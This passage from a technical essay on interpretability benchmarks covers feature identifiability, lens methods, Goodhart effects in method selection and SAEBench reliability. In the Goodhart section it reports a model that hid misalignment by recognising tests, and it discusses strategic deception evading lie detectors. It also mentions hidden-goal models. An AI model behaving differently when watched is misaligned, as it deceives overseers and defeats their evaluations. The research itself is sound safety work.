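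A task that needed one unit now needs two, and a limit of one unit excludes the correct predictor.

The main theorem uses such limits to find the variables. It searches for the tool that best fits all the tasks when each task's predictor may use no more units than the number of variables the task really depends on. Under certain assumptions, every such tool satisfies

$$\hat f(x) = D P f(x),$$

where $P$ changes the order of the variables and $D$ rescales each one. These are the harmless differences, so the tasks have determined the variables as far as any evidence could.

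The theorem requires infinitely many tasks, and it makes these assumptions about the labels, the variables and the tasks:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The distribution of labels reveals the predictor's output $\eta = W f(x)$ | $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y;\eta)\,\Vert\,p(y;\tilde\eta)\big) = 0 \Rightarrow \eta = \tilde\eta$ |
| No variable is always the same weighted sum of the others | Some inputs make $\big[f(x^{(1)}), \dots, f(x^{(m)})\big]$ invertible |
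| The tasks weight the variables in at least $m$ independent ways | Some $m$ rows of the tasks' weight matrices are linearly independent |
| Tasks that use the same set $S$ of variables weight them in varied proportions | $P(W_S\,a = 0) = 0$ for every such $S$ and every $a \neq 0$ |
| For any two variables, some task uses the first and not the second | $\bigcup_{S \,:\, j \notin S} S = \{1,\dots,m\} \setminus \{j\}$ for every $j$ |

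Tools A and B show why the last two are needed. Suppose the tasks use $z_1$ alone or both variables together, but never $z_2$ alone. A tool with the same number of units that reports $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$ then does as well as tool A on every task, so the tasks do not isolate $z_2$.

A version of the theorem that limits only the average number of units per task shows why the proportions need to vary. Take four equally common tasks: $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. Tool A needs one, one, two and two units, while tool B needs two, two, one and one. Both need six in total, so their averages are equal. If the tasks that combine the variables used many different proportions, such as $z_1 + 3z_2$, tool B would need two units for almost all of them, and tool A would have the lower average.

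Lachapelle and colleagues tested a practical version on images of simple 3D scenes, with a sparsity penalty instead of a strict limit. Each label was a weighted sum of a few known properties of the scene, plus noise. At some penalty strengths, the learned features matched the true properties with a high MCC, even when the properties were strongly correlated. Correlation can inflate the MCC, but a rival method did much worse on the same data. That method used a penalty that doesn't favour sparsity and then applied ICA, which assumes independent variables. Nearly all the versions recovered the right information, but some left the properties mixed together.

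Choosing the penalty strength remained a problem. Lachapelle and colleagues note that accuracy on held-out data cannot guide the choice, because mixed and unmixed features can predict equally well.

### When people choose the tasks

The theorem guarantees recovery of whichever variables make the tasks sparse. Lachapelle and colleagues say that the true variables depend partly on what the practitioner considers interpretable, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn a representation people can use. In a refinement loop, people choose the tasks but want to find the model's variables. The guarantee then applies only if each human task depends on a few of the model's variables, and researchers can't check this without knowing what those variables are. If people's concepts correspond to $u$ and $v$, a large and varied set of human tasks will reliably lead to tool B.

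The theorem also assumes that a task depends on a weighted sum of the variables, which isn't always true. A benchmark about black and white discs in Othello-GPT would break this assumption, because a disc's colour is a product of two of the model's variables.

The condition on the labels is easy to meet, because standard choices such as logistic regression satisfy it. Whether the variables vary enough depends on the test inputs. Joshi and colleagues describe data in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method that learns from such changes may find something real, but it will not separate sentiment from topic. Researchers can often fix this by writing new texts, such as angry and delighted reviews of the same film, if they have thought of both variables.

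A shortage of tasks is harder to fix. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which can weight a model's variables in at most 113 independent ways. The activations of even the small model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries. Separating every pair of variables would take many more tasks. Suppose a model has 10,000 variables and each task depends on 10 of them at random. A given task then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating a particular ordered pair, by using the first variable and not the second. There are about 100 million such pairs, so it would take about 18,000 tasks to bring the average number left unseparated below one. Human tasks are less varied than random ones, since people keep returning to the same subjects, such as sentiment, language and truthfulness.

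People also tend to test fixed categories, such as "French" or "deceptive", instead of sampling combinations in many proportions, so ties like the one between tools A and B can remain. Finally, the theorem assumes that there are no more variables than input dimensions. Superposition would violate this assumption if the inputs are a model's activations.

So most of the assumptions are doubtful for a large language model, but even if they fail, that does not prove the features are wrong. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the last assumption, the tasks would still separate some groups of variables from each other but leave the variables within each group mixed. That would still help a researcher who only needed to distinguish, say, deception from role-play.

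### A motif without its own neuron

The DNA language model that represented the CRP motif with single-position neurons shows how a reasonable human task can favour the wrong features.

Suppose there is one such neuron for each of the motif's 22 positions, active only at that position, and a benchmark asks whether a given base lies inside a CRP motif. If a tool reports these neurons accurately, its best unit would miss 21 of the 22 positions. A tool that merged all 22 neurons into a single "CRP" unit would be right every time. A probe would also give the false impression that the model has a single CRP unit, because training would find weights that add the position neurons together. The builder now distrusts the common practice in biology of using linear probes to show that a model contains a concept.

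Keeping the positions separate is useful to the model because predicting a base in the motif requires its position, and "inside CRP" alone does not determine whether the next letter should be G or T. Scoring tools on how well a few units account for the model's own predictions would therefore favour the position neurons over the merged unit.

The builder also found that the architecture affected which features appeared. DNA's two strands have complementary letters and are read in opposite directions, so any stretch can be read in two ways. Models without this symmetry built in learned many features that responded the same way to both readings. Models with it built in trained far more quickly but never seemed to learn such features. The builder doubts that sparse activations or similarity plots would reveal a partly learned symmetry to someone who wasn't already looking for it.

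This is an informal account of one small model, and the builder judged the neurons largely by eye, so it does not establish that the position neurons are the model's variables.

### The Jacobian lens and its successors

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is a tool for reading a language model's activations as words. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to the activation $h_\ell$ at one token affects the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

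$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output. An earlier tool, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates.

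Each direction in the J-lens corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary, so the tool can't directly show a concept that has no word or takes several tokens to express. Its developers acknowledge this limit, and they also found the lens's readings noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

The R-lens was designed to improve the early layers. According to *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, errors accumulate when researchers calculate the effect of an activation backwards through many layers. The R-lens reduces them by treating some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed during that calculation. Its developers compared it with the J-lens on five kinds of prompt for which they expected a particular unspoken word:

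| Kind of prompt | Example | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step fact | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Another language | "The opposite of 'big' is", in Spanish | small |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up their phones as a woman shops | fame |
| Misspelling | A reservation at a favourite "resturant" | restaurant |
| Rhyme | A couplet whose first line has a wagging tail in the fog | dog |

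A lens succeeded at a layer if the expected word was among its top ten there, and the developers averaged this over layers and kinds of prompt. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures tested, and its advantage grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens.

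This score is higher when a lens shows the word the testers expected earlier and in more layers. If a model doesn't use "Japan" until layer 14, a lens that shows it from layer 2 scores higher than one that first shows it at layer 14. The other nine words in the top ten don't affect the score, so a lens that mostly lists words associated with the prompt could do well. The score also depends on the model solving the problem in the steps a person would. A model might have learned to connect "fourth from the Sun" with "red" directly, and an accurate lens would then fail the test.

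Besides scoring the lenses, the developers removed the direction for the expected word from the activations on 30 of the two-step questions and measured how much less often the model answered correctly. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. Unlike a match with a list of expected words, this is evidence that the model uses something along that direction. But the test covers only words the developers chose, so it can't reveal a step they hadn't thought of.

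Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. It adopts the R-lens's changes, sorts each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate matrix to each cluster. It then combines the matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In the team's tests, the J++ lens showed the expected intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. They present the work as preliminary.

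Discarding poor readings probably removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove the reading of a concept the model represents that no single token names, since that reading may look like nonsense too. The R-lens developers' examples of "trash tokens" include half of the Chinese word for "awkward" and strings of punctuation. A test based on expected words can't distinguish a lens that removes only noise from one that also removes unfamiliar content, because neither kind of removal lowers the score.

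Outside tests of the original J-lens gave mixed results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic had requested, describes a replication of the paper's main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens useful mainly for generating hypotheses, and distinguishes the space the lens covers from the space the model thinks in. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer of that much smaller model. It fitted the lens on only 30 to 150 text sequences and scored it partly on how highly it ranked the correct final answer. A lens for unspoken intermediate steps need not do well on that measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

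### Rules for choosing tasks

Researchers should judge a benchmark's variety by which variables its tasks separate, rather than by how many tasks it has. Fifty datasets about the tone of reviews add little to one. To distinguish two concepts, researchers need one task that depends only on the first and another that depends only on the second. Looking for tasks on which the leading tools are expected to disagree also helps. For example, a task based on the sign of $z_1$ separates tools A and B, but the halfway task in the table cannot.

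*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) explains that the same applies to interventions. If a researcher changes two attention heads at once, the output changes by roughly a weighted sum of their two effects. Repeating the experiment measures that sum more precisely, but separating the effects requires a different combination of changes.

Some tasks should come from what the model was trained to do. For a language model, this means measuring how well a few features account for its next-token probabilities. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" (John the Ripper and the apostle John), but a benchmark based on topics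 would class it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. When they judged neurons by their contribution to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They used the J-lens to read these contributions, so the result partly shares its reliance on single words.

Lachapelle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training a language model to predict text determines its representation only up to an invertible linear mixture. Tools A and B differ by such a mixture, so the training objective alone can't distinguish them, and the limit on the number of features is still necessary.

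The model's mistakes are especially useful because they separate what the model computed from what the tester knows. The R-lens developers kept only the two-step and foreign-language questions that each model could answer correctly, where the model's intermediate step is likely to match the testers' expected word. If a model instead says that the fourth planet from the Sun is blue, a lens that tracks its reasoning might show "Neptune" or "Earth", whereas one that has come to favour the testers' answers would still show "Mars".

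Finally, some tasks should need no human labels at all. One option is to predict how the model's output will change under interventions that played no part in building the tool. Suppose the layer after $z_1$ and $z_2$ has two neurons. One outputs $z_1$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, the other does the same for $z_2$, and the model adds the results. Starting with both variables at zero, a researcher raises each tool's units, first separately and then together:

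| Tool | First unit raised | Second unit raised | Both raised | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, each unit raised by 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| B, each unit raised by $\sqrt 2$ | +2 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

The separate effects add up for tool A but not for tool B, because the model's next layer treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately. If that layer had responded to their sum and difference instead, the test would correctly have favoured B. In a transformer compiled from a known program, Erramilli likewise found that whether effects add up can depend on the units a researcher chooses.

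Neurons are an obvious starting point for such tests because the architecture applies its nonlinearity to each one separately and no benchmark was used to select them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Researchers still have to choose which units to change and which output to measure. Erramilli treats the choice of units as a hypothesis about the model, so a tool that predicts well in one set of units should still be compared with tools that use other units.

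## Limiting overfitting to the chosen tasks

Even a well-chosen benchmark can mislead researchers who use it to select methods, without anybody cheating. If 100 teams submit feature methods and the organisers keep the top scorer, the winner will probably be good, but probably also lucky in which tasks were chosen. This is one form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

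### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can weaken its connection to the goal.

Selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises it, which is called a **regressional** effect. This is why Kantamneni and colleagues didn't simply count the tasks on which an SAE probe came first.

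An **extremal** effect occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, increasing the sparsity penalty improves an SAE only up to a point. A researcher who had seen only weakly penalised SAEs could reasonably conclude that sparser is better.

A **causal** effect occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Similarly, the features a model uses may be easy to describe because they track something definite in the text. If researchers change an SAE to make its features easier to describe, the features' explanation scores will rise whether or not the model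 uses them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a high explanation score doesn't necessarily predict what happens when researchers intervene on the feature.

An **adversarial** effect involves another agent that responds to the measure. In automated labelling, one language model describes a feature and another judges the description. McCann argues that selecting the describing model for high scores will push it towards generic descriptions. The model under study can also respond. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. A deception detector refined on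 tests the model recognises could have the same problem.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each method's score is

$$S = Q + F,$$

where $Q$ is its quality (how closely its features match the model's variables) and $F$ is how well it happens to fit these particular tasks. Let both be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

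The standard deviation of $S$ is then $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 methods scores about $2.51 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 3.55$ on average. Quality and fit contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of the winner's score on average, or about 1.77.

If the researchers test the winner on fresh tasks with independent errors, its expected score falls to 1.77. Selection still helps, since a method of that quality is better than about 96% of the candidates. Selecting from 1,000 methods instead of 100 would raise the winner's expected quality to 2.29 and its expected score on the original tasks to 4.58. Selecting from more candidates therefore tends to find a better method, but the winner's original score also overstates its quality by more.

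*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' theorem provides a correction. For normal variables,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_F^2}\, S,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of quality and fit. In the example, the researchers should halve every score. In practice they don't know the fraction, but they can estimate it by scoring the same methods on two separate sets of tasks and calculating the correlation between the results. This only works if quality is the only thing that affects both sets of scores.

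### Fit that fresh tasks share

Tasks written by people have a lot in common. They tend to concern familiar concepts with short names and clear boundaries, often in English. Fit therefore has two parts,

$$F = C + P,$$

where $C$ is fit to what all human-chosen tasks share and $P$ is fit to the peculiarities of one set. Suppose that the two parts are independent and each accounts for half of the variance of $F$. The averages are then:

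| Method | Quality | Common fit | Peculiar fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 on one set of tasks | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.55 |
| The same method on fresh tasks of the same kind | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0 | 2.66 |
| Best of 100 on a very large number of such tasks | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Best of 100 by true quality | 2.51 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |

Testing on fresh tasks removes the part of the score specific to the chosen tasks but leaves the part common to human tasks. If the score falls from 3.55 to 2.66 and stays there on every later set, it still includes that common part, so 2.66 may not be the method's true quality. The Bayesian correction doesn't remove the common part either. Scores on two sets of human tasks have a correlation of 0.75 in this example, so the correction also gives $0.75 \times 3.55 = 2.66$.

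Adding more tasks of the same kind raises the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.05, but it also raises the common fit from 0.89 to 1.02, because the peculiar part no longer obscures it. In a refinement loop, each round starts from the previous winner and inherits its common fit. Surviving many rounds is therefore weak evidence of quality, because selection favours anything that raises the score, including common fit.

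The even split between $C$ and $P$ is an assumption, and researchers can't tell from scores on human tasks how much of a method's success comes from quality and how much from common fit. To separate the two, they need tasks made in a different way.

### When fit has heavier tails than quality

With normal distributions, choosing from more methods always improves the winner's expected quality, but it can reduce that quality if fit occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose each method has a 1% chance of exploiting a scoring flaw that adds 10 points. The best-scoring of 10 methods then has an average quality of 0.99, but the best-scoring of 100 has only 0.77. Without the flaw, the averages would have been 1.09 and 1.77. Among 100 methods, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the bonus, and such a method wins almost regardless of its quality.

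In a field of 1,000, about ten methods would have the bonus, and selection among those ten would favour quality again. But if fit has heavy tails, so that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution, there may always be a bigger flaw to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if fit and quality are independent and the tail of fit is sufficiently heavier,

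$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q + F \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[Q].$$

In other words, as the required score $t$ rises without limit, the methods that pass are on average no better than methods chosen at random. They also proved that if the tail of fit is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the methods that pass grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They too found that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

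Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, and a counterexample in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows how much depends on it. Suppose fit is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for methods whose quality is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. A score of 8 then requires either a quality of 8, which is eight standard deviations above average, or a fit of 7 to 9, which is only about four standard deviations above average. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore mediocre methods that fit the chosen tasks by luck. Harder selection would keep improving quality if fit varied equally for every method, so removing the error from only the best methods makes selection worse.

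Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about reward models but doesn't establish anything about feature benchmarks. Heavy tails require unbounded errors, so a simple precaution is to limit how much any one task can add to the total, for example by averaging ranks instead of raw scores.

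### One label for 101 features

McCann reanalysed a public collection of 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had given each feature a short label, but used only 235 different labels. Most features (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. The researchers noted that some of these 101 features were active in algebra or scientific text, while others predicted words such as "are" and "were".

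Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 = 9.5$ bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

McCann attributes this to Goodhart's law. The usual detection score measures how well a label predicts when a feature will be active, but not whether the label distinguishes that feature from similar ones. Selecting an automated labeller for this score doesn't favour "plural nouns in algebra" over "plural nouns" if the broader label scores as well.

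This may be true of automated labels, but the collection isn't evidence of it, because human experts wrote its labels and nobody selected them by score. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often but didn't measure them. The problem may also be smaller than the 82.1% figure implies. A model could represent plural nouns in several layers, and two models could both represent them, so the same label may be correct for some of the features. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless.

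The collisions show how a score can fail to reflect a difference that matters. If a researcher reports that a model uses its "plural nouns" feature to choose a verb, the label alone doesn't identify the feature. McCann proposes a discrimination score to fix this. For each feature, the tester finds neighbours, which are other features active on similar texts, then picks one text that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour. A language model must use the label to identify the original feature's text. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, no better than guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

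McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide each detection score by the number of features with that label. This would divide the score of every feature labelled "plural nouns" by 101, even if many of them do track plural nouns. Labellers could also avoid the penalty by adding meaningless detail to make each label unique. The discrimination score is harder to inflate this way because the added detail has to help predict the texts.

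### Understanding and the metric

Task scores can also influence which research gets done. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay criticising the proposal by DeepMind's team, argues that interpretability work can be judged by whether researchers have learned how a model works or by whether a method has improved a chosen number, such as the rate of detected deception. The pragmatic programme is supposed to use both measures, but the essay predicts that the second will dominate because it is easier to see. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort and must still compete with simpler methods that don't use them. Projects survive if they outperform these methods, whether or not anyone learned much from them.

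The essay's main example is natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement in the description, and the model that writes it may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. The essay concludes that these autoencoders fail to provide understanding and may also fail as safety monitors. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the descriptions improved on separate tests during training. However, a fluent description can be wrong about what the model was computing.

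The pragmatists Nanda, Engels and colleagues had already warned that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", then miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on a proxy but fail at the real goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. They also argue that a task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it.

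The team scaled back its own SAE work after poor results on a proxy task, which supports this reply. The essay, by contrast, has no data on which projects researchers have abandoned because of poor scores. However, the team's advice depends on someone thinking of how a proxy might fail. It works well for a lie detector that relies on explicit admissions, because people can easily imagine other kinds of lie, but it is less useful for a bias that affects every test the team can think of.

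### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The best evidence that selection by score can work comes from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and repeatedly tuned their models on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested models from the whole period on them.

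Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. In percentage points, the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 69%. The better model's lead therefore grew slightly, from 20 points to about 23. It should have shrunk if later models had mainly been fitting the old test images. The lead also grew on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, where each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

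Much of the fall in accuracy on this test for overfitting came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of crowdworkers, usually about ten per photograph, who judged that each photograph belonged to its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain the problem with coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that always land heads, the kept coins look two-headed until they are flipped again. Likewise, some of the new photographs had high ratings partly by luck, which is a regressional effect. When Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 people per photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy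 remained unexplained.

Recht and colleagues suggest that overfitting was limited because standard training methods produce fairly similar models, so researchers were choosing among fewer distinct alternatives than it seemed. They couldn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy equally. Their new test also used the same labelling process as the old one, so they couldn't tell whether models had adapted to that process.

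*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found that image classifiers had overfitted to the way ImageNet was labelled. The study kept the original photographs but relabelled them with a procedure that let people choose several labels for one picture. Among the less accurate half of the models, each point of accuracy gained on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

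Most ImageNet photographs labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, but ImageNet allows only one label. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had apparently learned which object the original labelling procedure tended to favour. This is a real example of common fit, and it would also raise the models' scores on new photographs labelled in the same way.

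Even so, the more accurate models generally remained better under the new labels. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that was deliberately very different from ImageNet. The main model designs, trained on it from scratch, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude from this and similar evidence that ImageNet rankings carry over to other image classification problems, but absolute scores do not.

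### Whether feature rankings would survive

Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three claims people base on a benchmark score: that a model will do as well on new data of the same kind, that it will do as well on other benchmarks, and that it is good at the task the benchmark represents. The third claim is fairly easy to support for ImageNet, because image classification means naming what people see in a picture, so human labels largely define success, even when some are wrong.

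Feature methods are meant to find the variables the model uses, so human labels don't define success, and a ranking of tools could be stable but wrong. In the earlier example, tool B mixed the model's two variables but still outscored tool A when most tasks concerned the variables' sum and difference. Rebuilding that benchmark with new tasks in the same proportions would give the same ranking every time, even though tool B is the wrong choice.

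Feature methods may also be too similar for their rankings to be stable. The ImageNet models in the replication ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy, so small errors seldom changed their order. Even so, the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs that differed so little that the newer ones' advantage could have been due to chance. In the earlier calculation, if quality varies half as much as fit, the best of 100 methods scores 2.80 on average, but quality contributes only 0.56 of that.

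Researchers could still borrow the relabelling test by keeping the texts in a feature benchmark and having people outside the project label them again, with different categories and more than one label per text. If the newest designs lost much of their advantage, they were probably overfitted to the old labels. If they kept it, that would rule out overfitting to those labels, but the designs could still favour human concepts in general. Random baselines can show how much of a score is possible without learned features, but not whether the learned features are the model's own.

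## Checking the benchmark against known answers and random baselines

Before using a benchmark to choose between feature methods, researchers should test the benchmark itself. Repeating a test on the same SAE should give nearly the same score, SAEs that recover more of the true features should score higher, and a method that has learned nothing should score clearly lower. In May 2026, Chanin ran the first two checks, and a version of the third, on SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs.

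### What SAEBench rewards

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight metrics so that researchers could judge SAEs by more than reconstruction and sparsity:

| Metric | An SAE scores well if |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | the model still predicts text well when its activations are replaced by the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | a language model can predict from a short description where a feature will be active |
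| Sparse probing | a few features are enough to predict a label such as sentiment |
| RAVEL | changing some features makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French |
| Feature absorption | a feature for words starting with S is active on all such words |
| Unlearning | suppressing some features removes knowledge of biology but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | removing a few features stops a biased probe from relying on the wrong attribute |
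| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | removing the features for one category harms only that category's probe |

Loss recovered is the only metric that doesn't use human concepts. Automated interpretability requires features to be describable in human language, and the other six metrics start from concepts that people chose.

For SCR, the tester trains a probe to recognise a profession on texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe can succeed by detecting gender. The tester then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much this improves the probe's accuracy on balanced texts. For TPP, the tester trains one probe for each of four professions and removes the features that matter most to one of the probes. If that probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. In both tests, the tester must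 choose how many features to remove.

Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to compare designs at several levels of sparsity. Many of the scores depend strongly on how many features are active at once, so a new design can appear better just because its SAE activates more or fewer features.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin audited five of these metrics and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. The older version uses five datasets, while sae-probes uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study and tunes its probes more carefully.

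The first test was to score one published SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE had about 65,000 features and was trained on Gemma-2-2B. Since it was the same SAE every time, any variation in its scores came from the scoring. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average for the sae-probes score and 39% for TPP with ten features removed.

Chanin used these results to calculate how far apart two scores must be before a researcher can trust the difference. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. The minimum reliable difference at the usual 95% level is then

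$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt2 \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The multiplier would be 1.96 instead of 2.78 if $s$ were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

The audit also includes scores for a smaller SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the same layer of the same model. These are the averages for both SAEs:

| Score | 65,000 features | 16,000 features | Difference | Minimum reliable difference |
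|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten features removed | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.083 |

If a researcher ran each test once and got these averages, the larger SAE would be reliably ahead on RAVEL and automated interpretability, and the smaller one on SCR. The TPP difference could easily be due to chance, even though the smaller SAE's score is almost 50% higher.

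Sparse probing is a borderline case, since 0.034 falls just short of 0.035. The researcher could settle it by running the test five times on each SAE and comparing the averages. The minimum reliable difference would then be

$$2.31 \times 0.009 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.013,$$

and the smaller SAE would be reliably ahead. But on the 113 tasks of sae-probes, the two SAEs are tied. The threshold only allows for the variation between repeated runs of one test, so a reliable difference can still be due to which five datasets the test uses.

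### Scores during training

An SAE starts with random weights, so a good measure of its quality should rise as it trains. Chanin trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more features were removed, but rose when ten or fewer were removed. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of ten features.

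The other scores mostly improved with training, but they varied a lot between checkpoints. Chanin divided the spread among the four SAEs by this variation and got a ratio of about 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

These four SAEs were deliberately very different, but researchers in a refinement loop usually compare similar ones. Chanin therefore also took four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting and trained each three times. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the versions from chance variation: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. On ordinary sparse probing with one feature, a different version scored highest in each of the three repeats, so a researcher who trained each version only once would have picked one by chance.

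The scores also agreed less about similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. (A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.)

### Synthetic data with known features

Reconstruction error was the steadiest score, but a score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. Testing this requires data whose true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built such data by choosing 16,384 random directions $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space and generating each artificial activation as

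$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. On average, only about 34 of the strengths are above zero.

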